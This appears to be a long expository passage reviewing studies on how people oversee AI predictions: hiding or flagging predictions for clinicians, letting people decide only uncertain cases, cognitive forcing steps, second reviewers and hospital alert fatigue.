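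Researchers often estimate the benefit of hiding predictions by assuming that people will then decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The clinicians read cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can each cause it, alone or together, and each has its own standard treatment. A model scored every patient from 0 to 100 on each of these three causes.

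Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of those six included at least one prediction that the researchers had chosen to hide. One group of clinicians saw these predictions anyway. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of these predictions, but could still see the patient's other scores.

The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction. They also hid a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect rule, but about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A system in actual use would not know the correct diagnoses, so this test was very favorable to withholding.

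The table shows results for the selected predictions, with 95% intervals in brackets. The diagnosis figures come from an earlier version of the paper and the treatment figures from the revised version, where the accuracy figures are two or three points lower.

| | No AI | Selected predictions shown | Selected predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
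| Missed diagnoses | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| False diagnoses | 27% (14–45) | 43% (25–62) | 21% (10–37) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Missed treatments | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Missed diagnoses and treatments are shares of the conditions that patients really had. False diagnoses and unneeded treatments are shares of the conditions they did not have. (The accuracy and error rates come from separate statistical models, so they don't fit together exactly.)

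Showing the predictions, which were mostly wrong, clearly hurt accuracy. Hiding them recovered most of the lost accuracy in diagnosis but less than half of it in treatment. When they were hidden, though, missed diagnoses were 18% more common than with no AI, and missed treatments were 35% more common.

#### How far the intervals overlap

The interval for missed treatments was 22% to 42% without AI and 31% to 53% with predictions hidden. These intervals overlap, but the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05). Much of the uncertainty in each interval probably comes from differences among patients and clinicians, which partly cancel in the comparison because many of the same patients and clinicians appear in both conditions. The increase in missed diagnoses was not significant.

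Overlap matters more when comparing hiding wrong predictions with showing them, which is the comparison a hospital would care about most. The published tests compare each arrangement only with no AI. The two groups had roughly 375 and 400 relevant cases. If each case supplied one decision, the difference in accuracy would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The eight-point advantage from hiding wrong predictions in diagnosis is therefore borderline, and the five-point advantage in treatment could easily be chance.

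Needed treatments were missed about as often when the predictions were hidden (42%) as when they were shown (41%). Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the missed treatments. The study's registered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which was almost the same with predictions hidden as with no AI. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or declining effort may explain some of the later misses.

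### How silence can look like a "no"

Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure. The screen shows a score of 85 for pneumonia and 10 for COPD. For heart failure, it shows a message that the model defers. A clinician may prescribe antibiotics for the pneumonia and stop there, because they treat the only condition marked as likely.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. Clinicians may take the missing score to mean that the condition is absent, or the visible scores may bring the other causes to mind more easily and make them seem more likely. The researchers had tried to prevent the misunderstanding by requiring clinicians in this group to select a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing. Passing that check evidently did not prevent the message from influencing them.

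If clinicians read a withheld prediction as a "no", they should miss more real conditions and make fewer false diagnoses. The diagnosis figures fit this pattern. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% and false ones fell from 27% to 21%, although neither change was significant. The treatment figures fit only partly. Missed treatments rose, but unneeded ones stayed at about 40%, so clinicians did not simply become more reluctant to treat.

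The notice did make the cases seem slightly harder to clinicians. On a four-point scale, they rated the difficulty at 1.27 on average with predictions hidden, 1.20 with predictions shown and 1.17 without AI. A reviewer can therefore find a case harder after a flag without deciding it any better.

Experience with decision aids may reduce the harm from hiding predictions. Compared with no AI, hiding predictions raised missed treatments by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision aid in their practice, but by only two points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not be the reason.

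Withholding a prediction probably causes the most trouble when a screen has several predictions and only some are missing. The bail judges, radiologists and forecasters in earlier sections made only one decision about each case. Jabbour and colleagues draw the same distinction between their study and the conservation task, where people saw either the whole prediction or none of it. A hospital could test whether a fuller message, such as "heart failure not assessed: decide whether to treat", prevents the missed treatments.

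### When hiding predictions costs more than it saves

Hiding a correct prediction deprives the reviewer of help. In the earlier version of the clinicians' results, showing correct predictions raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 85%, while hiding the predictions the rule selected, most of which were wrong, raised it from 56% to 64%. From these figures we can roughly estimate how precise the rule must be before hiding predictions does more good than harm.

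If a share e of the hidden predictions are wrong, the gain in points is about

8e − 5(1 − e)

This is zero when e is 5/13, or 38%. For treatment, the figures are five points gained and four lost, so the break-even precision is 44%. The estimate assumes that clinicians do as well when a correct prediction is hidden as they do without AI, which may be too generous. Each of the differences also has a wide margin of error.

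Even so, precision of about 40% is hard to reach. If the model is well calibrated, a rule that hides low-confidence predictions can't exceed 50%, so to reach 40% it would have to hide only predictions that were close to coin tosses. When correct, those predictions probably help less than the average correct one, which would lower the required precision somewhat, but hiding the wrong ones would also prevent less harm.

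The break-even point also depends on whether the model or the reviewer is better at the task. Brown and colleagues explored this in their emergency-department simulation, in which an auditor model hides predictions that it rates as likely to be poor. They took clinicians' decisions from hospital records and used rules to simulate how the predictions would change those decisions. They did not test this with clinicians.

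In the simulation, a clinician always accepted predictions for certain patients, such as the elderly or those with at least five chronic conditions, and accepted 20% of predictions for the rest. But the clinician changed a decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome than the clinician had. When the auditor hid a prediction, the clinician kept the original decision.

The triage task was to predict death or transfer to intensive care, and the discharge task was to predict a return to the hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUROC for an ordinary model and a range for the three auditing methods.

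| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding predictions lost much of the model's benefit in triage, where the model was better than the clinicians. For discharge, where the clinicians were better, it prevented most or all of the harm, and at Vanderbilt it did slightly better than clinicians alone, by at most 0.009. One auditing method gave exactly the same result there as clinicians alone, which suggests that it hid nearly every prediction that would have changed a decision. At Beth Israel, switching the model off would have been better than using any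 of the auditors.

The simulation assumes that a hidden prediction doesn't affect a clinician's judgment. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption, and their results cast doubt on it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians might read meaning into a missing alert. They also warn that people who learn that the system hides its bad predictions may trust the visible ones too much. If the model later deteriorates and nobody updates the auditor, more visible predictions will be wrong.

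The clinicians' survey shows little sign of this extra trust. Diagnostic accuracy on visible, correct predictions was 86% in the group with some predictions hidden and 85% in the other group. But each clinician saw only six cases with AI, which is hardly enough to form a habit.

### Letting people decide only the uncertain cases

Another arrangement gives the uncertain cases to people and automates the rest. Agarwal and colleagues tested it in their fact-checking experiment, where participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, a leading language model when the experiment ran in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

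In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers used the results to predict which arrangement would work best, and then tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new participants.

The method compares how often people are right after seeing a given estimate with how often the AI would be right if it chose the more likely answer. The table shows three points from the first stage.

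| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone | People who see the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% right | 73% right |
| 57% | 57% right | 64% right |
| 81% | 81% right | 79% right |

People were more accurate than GPT-4o when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and less accurate outside that range. When its estimate was 50%, and it could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. Participants reported using outside sources for 64% of statements, which GPT-4o could not do because it had no internet access.

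#### Less effort when the AI is confident

People spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true. Some of this difference may be because those statements were easier. In the second stage, people who saw no individual estimates were also somewhat more accurate on statements where the AI was confident.

The random comparison in the second stage avoids this problem but averages over all statements. Showing the estimates reduced the time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this drop in effort reduced accuracy only modestly. Participants also overrated their own information. When they declared a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time.

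#### The best arrangement

The table compares the five arrangements with full automation. The times average over all statements and count those decided by the AI as zero.

| Who decides, and what people see | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without individual estimates | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
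| People decide everything and see one of three broad estimates | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without individual estimates | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the estimate | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |

The best policy sends the uncertain cases to people and shows them the AI's estimate. It was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the estimates visible, and it took less than half the human time. But because an estimate near 50% contains little information, showing it on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points over hiding it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.44).

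The three broad estimates did as well as the exact ones, so the labels "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true" might be enough where people must make every decision. However, the researchers showed the broad estimates as numbers and did not test these labels or any warning.

The advantage of using people shrinks as the AI improves. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues combine their results on human accuracy with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. They calculate that the best policy would send far fewer statements to people, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They ran no new trial with people, so this forecast assumes people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to the old ones.

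### Comparing the three arrangements

The arrangements differ most in what happens when the flagging rule makes a mistake. This table compares them for a rule that flags low-confidence predictions.

| Arrangement | Flagged prediction is wrong | Flagged prediction is right | Unflagged prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show it with a warning | Reviewer may still accept it | Reviewer may overturn it | Reviewer may catch it |
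| Hide it | Reviewer avoids its pull but may misread the silence | Reviewer loses its help | Reviewer may catch it |
| Let people decide only flagged cases | Reviewer may correct it | Reviewer may overturn it | The error stands |

Letting the model decide the unflagged cases is the only arrangement in which no one can catch a confident error. It still performed best in the fact-checking experiment because the model's confidence estimates were well calibrated and people introduced more errors than they corrected. If the model's confidence were badly wrong for some rare kind of case, as in the intensive-care data, the same arrangement could let through a whole class of mistakes.

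The fact-checking result is a poor guide to the effect of bad predictions, because its uncertain estimates correctly reflected how little the AI knew, and a well-founded 50% does not push anyone toward the wrong answer. The clinicians' survey is more relevant because the researchers selected individual predictions that were wrong, including any that looked confident. It is the best evidence here that showing a wrong prediction does harm and that hiding it may undo part of that harm. Brown and colleagues simulated a model that is worse than its users overall, but their result depends on invented rules for how those users behave.

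This evidence doesn't show whether a warning works better than hiding the same prediction, because Radensky and colleagues had no group with hidden predictions and Jabbour and colleagues had no group with a warning. For calibrated predictions near 50%, the choice probably has little effect on accuracy, and the legal objections to hiding a prediction may be reason enough to show it. Hiding could matter a great deal when the model is confident but wrong, but a rule based on the model's own confidence would still show those predictions.

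## Making the reviewer slow down

A reviewer can read a warning, or a notice that the model defers, and still decide in two seconds. Some systems therefore add a step that the reviewer must complete before moving on. Medicine already uses such steps, including checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and instructions to rule out an alternative. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions, because their purpose is to interrupt a quick judgment and force a slower one. A flag could trigger any of these five:

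| Step | What the reviewer must do | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Forced wait | Wait a set time, either before the prediction appears or before answering | Accepting a wrong prediction at a glance |
| Decision first | Record an answer, then see the prediction and keep or change the answer | Moving toward a wrong prediction before forming a view |
| Extra click | Ask for the prediction, and perhaps confirm the request | Consulting a model that is worse than the reviewer |
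| Written reason | Explain the decision | Accepting or overturning a prediction on a hunch |
| Second reviewer | Get another person's judgment | One person's oversight |

The way a step slows reviewers down can change which mistakes it prevents. If reviewers have to justify only their overrides, accepting the prediction is easier than overriding it. That should reduce mistaken overrides, but it will probably reduce correct ones too. The child welfare hotline's rule that a supervisor must approve overrides also makes accepting easier. Requiring a reason only when reviewers accept a flagged prediction makes overriding easier instead.

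### More time is not more thought

A reviewer who has to wait 30 seconds may recheck the number of bathrooms or may think about something else. People can even be more accurate in less time. In the fact-checking experiment, those who saw the AI's estimates spent less time on each statement and were right more often.

Whether people check a prediction also depends on how hard it is to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Under a forced wait, the reviewer saves no time by skipping the check, but the wait doesn't make checking any easier.

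Reviewers also need a reason to care. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes over-reliance on AI partly to the usual incentives, and reports that changing them reduced it and improved the joint performance of people and AI.

### Three forcing steps in a meal-planning task

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of these steps in *To Trust or to Think*. They analyzed results from 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

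Three designs included a forcing step. In one, people waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In another, they chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In the third, the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button. Two plain designs showed the suggestion immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. The sixth design had no AI. Most of the published results pool the three forcing designs into one group and the two plain designs into another.

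| Choosing the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced over-reliance. But when the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people with no AI. The steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

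In the published averages, people chose the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with the plain designs and 67% with a forcing step when the AI was right. The forcing steps gained 19 points on wrong suggestions and lost about five on right ones. By the formula for a flag's gain, they improve overall accuracy when more than about 21% of the suggestions are wrong, and in this experiment 25% were. For the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, they gained only six points and again lost about five, so more than about 44% of the suggestions would have to be wrong. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, and the differences in overall accuracy were not significant.

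This is a good argument for using such steps selectively. If half the suggestions a rule flagged were wrong, and people responded to the step as they did here, the step would raise accuracy on the choice of ingredient by about seven points in the flagged cases. Buçinca and colleagues propose saving the strongest steps for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

We can't tell from the experiment which step to choose, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The researchers did not report decision times, so we don't know whether people with a forcing step spent longer thinking. The confidence message was in effect a low-confidence flag, and people who saw it did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

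#### Who benefited and who objected

Participants also answered four questions about their need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues split the participants into halves by score and concluded that the forcing steps mainly helped the higher-scoring half.

| Correct when the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|
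| Ingredient, high need for cognition | 8% | 29% |
| Ingredient, low need for cognition | 9% | 26% |
| Full decision, high need for cognition | 2% | 11% |
| Full decision, low need for cognition | 3% | 6% |

The two halves gained almost equally on the ingredient. The conclusion rests on the full decision, where the gain was significant for one half but not the other. That is weak evidence of a difference, because the researchers tested each half separately and did not test whether one gained more than the other.

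People did not much dislike the forcing steps. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with a forcing step and 3.78 without one. The difference was not significant, and both ratings were well above the 3.13 for working without AI. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but the task no harder. The half with a high need for cognition objected more clearly, trusting the forcing designs less (3.56 against 3.89) and liking them less (3.44 against 3.75). The other half showed no such dislike.

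Across all participants, those who liked and trusted their design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. An organization that chose a design by asking reviewers which they preferred could therefore pick the wrong one. The preference is not surprising, because people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to an analysis of more than 100 studies described in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*.

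### Mixed results in later experiments

Later tests have not consistently reproduced the drop in over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The failure was most pronounced among people with a low need for cognition.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder method. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network (264 people) or corrected spelling and grammar (210 people). Each saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation that left them something to work out, or no explanation. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation. Full explanations made the answer easy to check and, according to *AI Watchdog*, reduced over-reliance further.

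*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a written reason, an experiment on AI-assisted writing. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that an AI had written for jobs such as analyzing product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One group had to answer questions about what the plan assumed, and another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mention of the error.

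People who answered questions about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered a change to the plan missed the most. Those two groups differed significantly, but neither differed significantly from the group that got no questions. So the choice of question seems to matter, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that either question is better than none.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, the group with the assumption questions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that the group without questions had, even though its raw accuracy was higher. The ranking of the tasks also reversed, so that plans with errors seemed easier to judge than plans without. The researchers may have swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback, in which case the questions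 helped. If the coding is right, the questions made feedback less accurate.

### An extra click before the prediction

A request button lets reviewers choose whether to see the prediction. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 100 participants answer 60 multiple-choice questions on American foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could click a button to see a language model's answer, and the researchers added a second button for people who seemed to know more than the model.

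Everyone first took a quiz with five questions on each topic. In one group of 53, anyone who beat the model's expected score on a topic had to click twice to see its answers on that topic. Between the two clicks, a message asked whether they really wanted to see the prediction and compared the model's accuracy with their own. This happened to 49 people in mathematics, 42 in foreign policy and 12 in computer science. Nobody did well enough to get the extra step in biology.

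Requests for the model's answers fell significantly in all four topics, including biology. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who had learned they were better than the model at mathematics may have assumed it was also poor at biology, or gained confidence in general. Participants' ratings of the model and of themselves fit both explanations. The drop in biology requests is worrying because nobody had beaten the model on that part of the quiz, so its help was likely to be most useful there.

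Accuracy did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues describe the fall in requests as reduced over-reliance, but people could make a request without accepting a wrong answer. Some people clicked out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. The researchers recorded only final answers, so they couldn't tell when the model had changed someone's mind.

The result also doesn't show that a second click works by itself, since the click always came with the message about accuracy. That message could easily be wrong about an individual. A person who gets 60% of questions right in the long run will score at least four out of five on about a third of five-question quizzes, and so look better than a model that is right 70% of the time.

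A delay before the prediction can have much the same effect as a click if people can go on without waiting. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for medical emergencies with short written cases, a countdown clock and recommendations that appeared partway through. Participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in 103 of 306 decisions where it was correct and 31 of 102 where it was wrong. The delay kept them from seeing about a third of the recommendations, whether right or wrong, so it did not filter out the bad ones.

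### Pausing only when trust is high

The steps described so far depend on the case or on the reviewer's skill. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) based them on how much the reviewer trusted the AI at that moment. Participants worked through 30 problems. For each, they gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

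Requiring everyone in these experiments to decide first did not prevent over-reliance. Among doctors whose first diagnosis differed from the AI's, those with high trust switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. Doctors with low trust made the opposite mistake, rejecting 68% of correct AI diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at higher levels of trust.

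The researchers tested pauses on school science questions with two possible answers. Participants were right 67% of the time without help, and the AI was right 71% of the time. In one group, whenever a participant's trust was above 8, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's prediction, and were asked to consider it carefully, before giving a final answer. The pause reduced over-reliance and improved final accuracy in these cases.

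For participants who trusted the AI too little (trust below 5), the researchers tried showing a ten-second message before the prediction, saying that the AI was thinking. It did not make people more willing to accept correct predictions or improve accuracy. A ten-second pause did help people who trusted the AI too much, but they had the prediction on the screen during the pause. The messages were also worded differently, so the difference in results could be due to trust, timing or wording.

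#### Occasional or constant steps

Srinivasan and Thomason compared showing explanations selectively with showing them on every question, though they did not test a pause on every question. Showing people reasons why the AI might be wrong only when their trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved final accuracy by 8% to 20% in those cases. Showing such reasons on every question helped less, and when the AI's confidence was too high, people with high trust did worse than if they had seen no reasons.

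When trust in the AI was low, another group saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer and had to wait 15 seconds before responding. This also worked better when used only occasionally, and doctors who got it every time became less accurate. The wait and the explanation always came together, so we can't tell which one reduced accuracy.

These results suggest that an added step is more useful when people see it rarely, but they do not show that trust is the best way to decide when to add it. Testing that would require another group that gets the same number of pauses at random times, like the random flags described earlier. The method is also hard to use outside an experiment. Participants reported their trust after every problem, just after learning the right answer, but a parole board may wait years to learn whether it was right. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from people's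 behavior, but could not do so accurately.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose 30 of 100 flagged yes-or-no predictions are wrong, and each reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the right ones. The table shows the expected results if the reviewers' judgments are independent, and if their judgments have a correlation of 0.5 because both reviewers see the same prediction and are drawn toward it.

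| Who can overturn a prediction | Errors corrected | Right predictions overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 12.0 | 3.5 | +8.5 |
| Either of two independent reviewers | 19.2 | 6.8 | +12.4 |
| Either of two correlated reviewers | 15.6 | 5.2 | +10.4 |
| Two independent reviewers who must agree | 4.8 | 0.2 | +4.6 |
| Two correlated reviewers who must agree | 8.4 | 1.8 | +6.6 |

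If either person can overturn a prediction, the correlation reduces the benefit of a second reviewer from 3.9 extra correct decisions to 1.9. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer would add no correct decisions.

The rule for settling disagreements matters at least as much. Requiring two reviewers to agree before overturning a prediction makes the results worse here because it blocks most of the corrections. But if only 10 of the 100 predictions were wrong, one reviewer would reduce the number of correct decisions by 0.5 on balance, two independent reviewers who could each overturn a prediction would reduce it by 2.4, and two who had to agree would increase it by 1.4. Requiring agreement therefore works better when the flagging rule picks out mostly correct predictions, while letting either reviewer overturn a prediction works better when the rule is precise.

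Seeing the same prediction can push two reviewers toward the same answer. The size of this effect will vary, but it can be large. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind that a flagging rule would send for review. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. A second reviewer who saw the same screen would often repeat the first one's mistake. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same pattern. This is some reason to hide the prediction from the second reviewer until they have recorded a decision. The first reviewer's answer should stay hidden too, since it could influence them in the same way.

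Noticing an error also doesn't guarantee finding the right answer. In the same experiment, people who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 29% of the time. A second reviewer with the same file and knowledge may agree that the prediction looks doubtful and still be unable to correct it.

### Choosing a step for flagged cases

The evidence for better decisions is most direct for the short pause after the prediction, which raised final accuracy when trust was high. But that was one experiment on school science questions, and participants learned the right answer after each one. There is evidence that waiting before the prediction, deciding first and asking for the prediction, as a group, help reviewers correct more errors, but not that they improve decisions overall. They are worth trying where a large share of the flagged predictions are wrong. Deciding first also leaves a record of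 the reviewer's initial answer, so an organization can count how often the prediction changed a right answer to a wrong one. But the organization can't tell from this record what the reviewer would have done without deciding first.

Requiring an extra click to see a model's prediction has changed how often people consult it, but has not clearly changed their accuracy. Requiring reviewers to answer questions has so far added work without reliably improving on asking nothing, and the same may be true of requiring written reasons. All of these steps make decisions take longer, so an organization that measures only review time could mistake slower reviews for more careful ones.

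## Workload, repeated alerts and the cases without a flag

Reviewers who spend ten more minutes on a flagged case have ten minutes less for other work. In an invented example, an organization flags 1,000 of its 10,000 cases, and 30% of the flagged predictions are wrong. If the flag changes reviewers' behavior as in the earlier gain formula example, it adds 2.5 right decisions per 100 flagged cases, or 25 in total. The extra review takes 167 hours, or 6.7 hours for each added right decision. That may be worthwhile if each of those decisions catches a hemorrhage that doctors would have missed, but not if each sets a slightly better price for an apartment.

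The organization could easily lose those 25 right decisions. Suppose it lowers its threshold and flags another 1,000 cases, of which only 10% have wrong predictions. Flagging them leads to 2.5 fewer right decisions per 100 cases, which cancels the whole gain, and doubles the hours spent on closer review. The gain would also disappear if reviewers' accuracy on the 9,000 unflagged cases fell by just 0.28 percentage points, because they would make 25 more mistakes.

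Such a fall could happen without anyone intending it. If the organization hires no one, the 167 hours have to come from other work. Taking them evenly from the unflagged cases would remove 67 seconds from each, more than a fifth of the time if a reviewer normally spends five minutes on a case.

### Why precision falls when errors are rare

The property firm's flag precision fell when it switched to a better model, and the same can happen with any rule as errors become rare. The table shows what happens with 10,000 predictions if a rule flags 60% of wrong predictions and 5% of right ones.

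| Share of predictions that are wrong | Wrong predictions flagged | Right predictions flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 400 | 75% |
| 5% | 300 | 475 | 39% |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 0.2% | 12 | 499 | 2% |

The rule separates right predictions from wrong ones equally well in every row. But when errors are rare, even a small share of the right predictions outnumbers all the wrong ones. The workload also stops shrinking, because the rule flags about 500 right predictions however few errors remain. The reviewers in the earlier example needed a precision of 20% to break even, so with them this rule would start to do harm once fewer than about 2% of predictions were wrong.

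*The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a 2013 review of warnings to pharmacists, describes a hospital trial that ended early because of false alerts. The software wrongly listed some drugs as unsafe in pregnancy and wrongly identified some patients as pregnant. Few patients are both pregnant and about to receive a dangerous drug, so even occasional mistakes could outnumber the correct warnings.

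A better rule can greatly reduce false alerts. In another study in that review, 32% of the alerts about drugs for patients with poor kidney function were false. A year after the alerts switched to a separate kidney-function cutoff for each drug, 0.5% were false.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Prescribing software commonly warns clinicians about allergies, drug interactions and doses. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, cite earlier studies of drug-safety systems in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

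*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports on alerts of all kinds, including drug alerts, in one institution's medical records for the first half of 2023. About 3.7 million of them interrupted someone's work, which is more than 20,000 a day. Eleven of the 1,500 different interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the others about 75% of the time. An institution in this position could remove much of the burden by repairing or switching off a few alerts.

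Overriding an alert is often appropriate. When researchers checked overrides of medication alerts, they judged about 60% appropriate. If clinicians override 90 of 100 alerts and 60% of those overrides are right, they correctly dismiss 54 alerts and wrongly dismiss 36. The override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians read an alert and sensibly rejected it or no longer read it.

The second problem is alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alerts because they see so many, most of them useless. A clinician who closes every alert unread makes the same decisions as one who gets none, so r and h don't change and the only effect is lost time. Alert fatigue does harm when clinicians close a correct alert without reading it.

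Fatigue could explain why clinicians override the most frequent alerts so often, but poor design would be a simpler explanation. A badly designed alert appears in many cases where it doesn't apply, so it is both frequent and easy to reject. Reducing the number of alerts is a better test of fatigue, because if fatigue is the cause, clinicians should pay more attention to the alerts that remain.

Reducing the number of alerts has had modest results. After one attempt removed warnings about drug interactions of intermediate severity, the share of alerts that clinicians accepted rose from about 5.3% to 7.4%. The share may have risen without clinicians reading the alerts more carefully. Suppose they accept one of 50 intermediate alerts and four of 50 severe ones, or 5% overall. Removing the intermediate alerts raises the acceptance rate to 8% even if responses to the severe ones stay the same.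 A fair test would compare responses to the same severe alerts before and after the change.

In another hospital system, a machine-learning model suppressed some alerts, and the overall rate of orders did not fall. This suggests that clinicians can do without some alerts, but not that they use the remaining ones better.

### Alerts about unusual prescriptions and treatments

Some hospital software flags orders unlike those that similar patients received. These alerts show how often an unusual order turns out to be a mistake, which is relevant to any rule that flags unusual cases. But they check a clinician's decision, not an algorithm's prediction, so they can't show how people respond to a doubtful prediction.

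#### How the alerts work

Hauskrecht and colleagues built theirs from the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients. For each drug and laboratory test, a model estimated how likely clinicians were to order it for a patient in a given condition. The software then scored what the clinicians actually did:

anomaly score = 1 − P(action | patient's condition)

If 95% of similar patients received heparin, which prevents blood clots, and this patient did not, the probability of leaving it out is 0.05 and the score is 0.95. The software scored each action against the patient's condition beforehand and again against their condition a day later. It kept the lower score, so a decision that made sense by the next day ranked low. If leaving out heparin scored 0.95 the first time but only 0.30 the second, the alert score was 0.30.

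The researchers gave 222 alerts to 15 physicians, most of them in advanced training. Three physicians judged each alert, and the majority view counted.

| What the alert pointed out | Alerts | Useful | Physicians would act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing laboratory test | 101 | 66% | 65% |
| A drug that clinicians would usually have stopped | 66 | 49% | 46% |
| A missing drug | 55 | 40% | 33% |
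| All alerts | 222 | 55% | 51% |

One useful alert concerned a patient who took a thyroid hormone before surgery. The hospital had ordered it for one week, the patient stayed longer, and nobody renewed the order. Another alert recommended heparin, which would have been dangerous, for a patient who had gone back to surgery because of persistent bleeding. The bleeding was recorded only in the written progress notes, which the software could not use. This reverses Meehl's broken-leg example, because the clinicians had already acted on the fact the software lacked, and the alert flagged a sound decision.

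#### Fewer alerts, or fewer missed errors

The 55% precision is probably higher than a hospital would get by showing every candidate alert, because the researchers chose the 222 alerts from 4,870 candidates and favored those with high scores. Of the 99 alerts with scores of 0.8 or more, 66 were useful, compared with 55 of the other 123. A hospital that showed only alerts with scores of 0.8 or more would cut the number of alerts by more than half and raise precision from 55% to about two-thirds, but it would lose 45% of the useful alerts.

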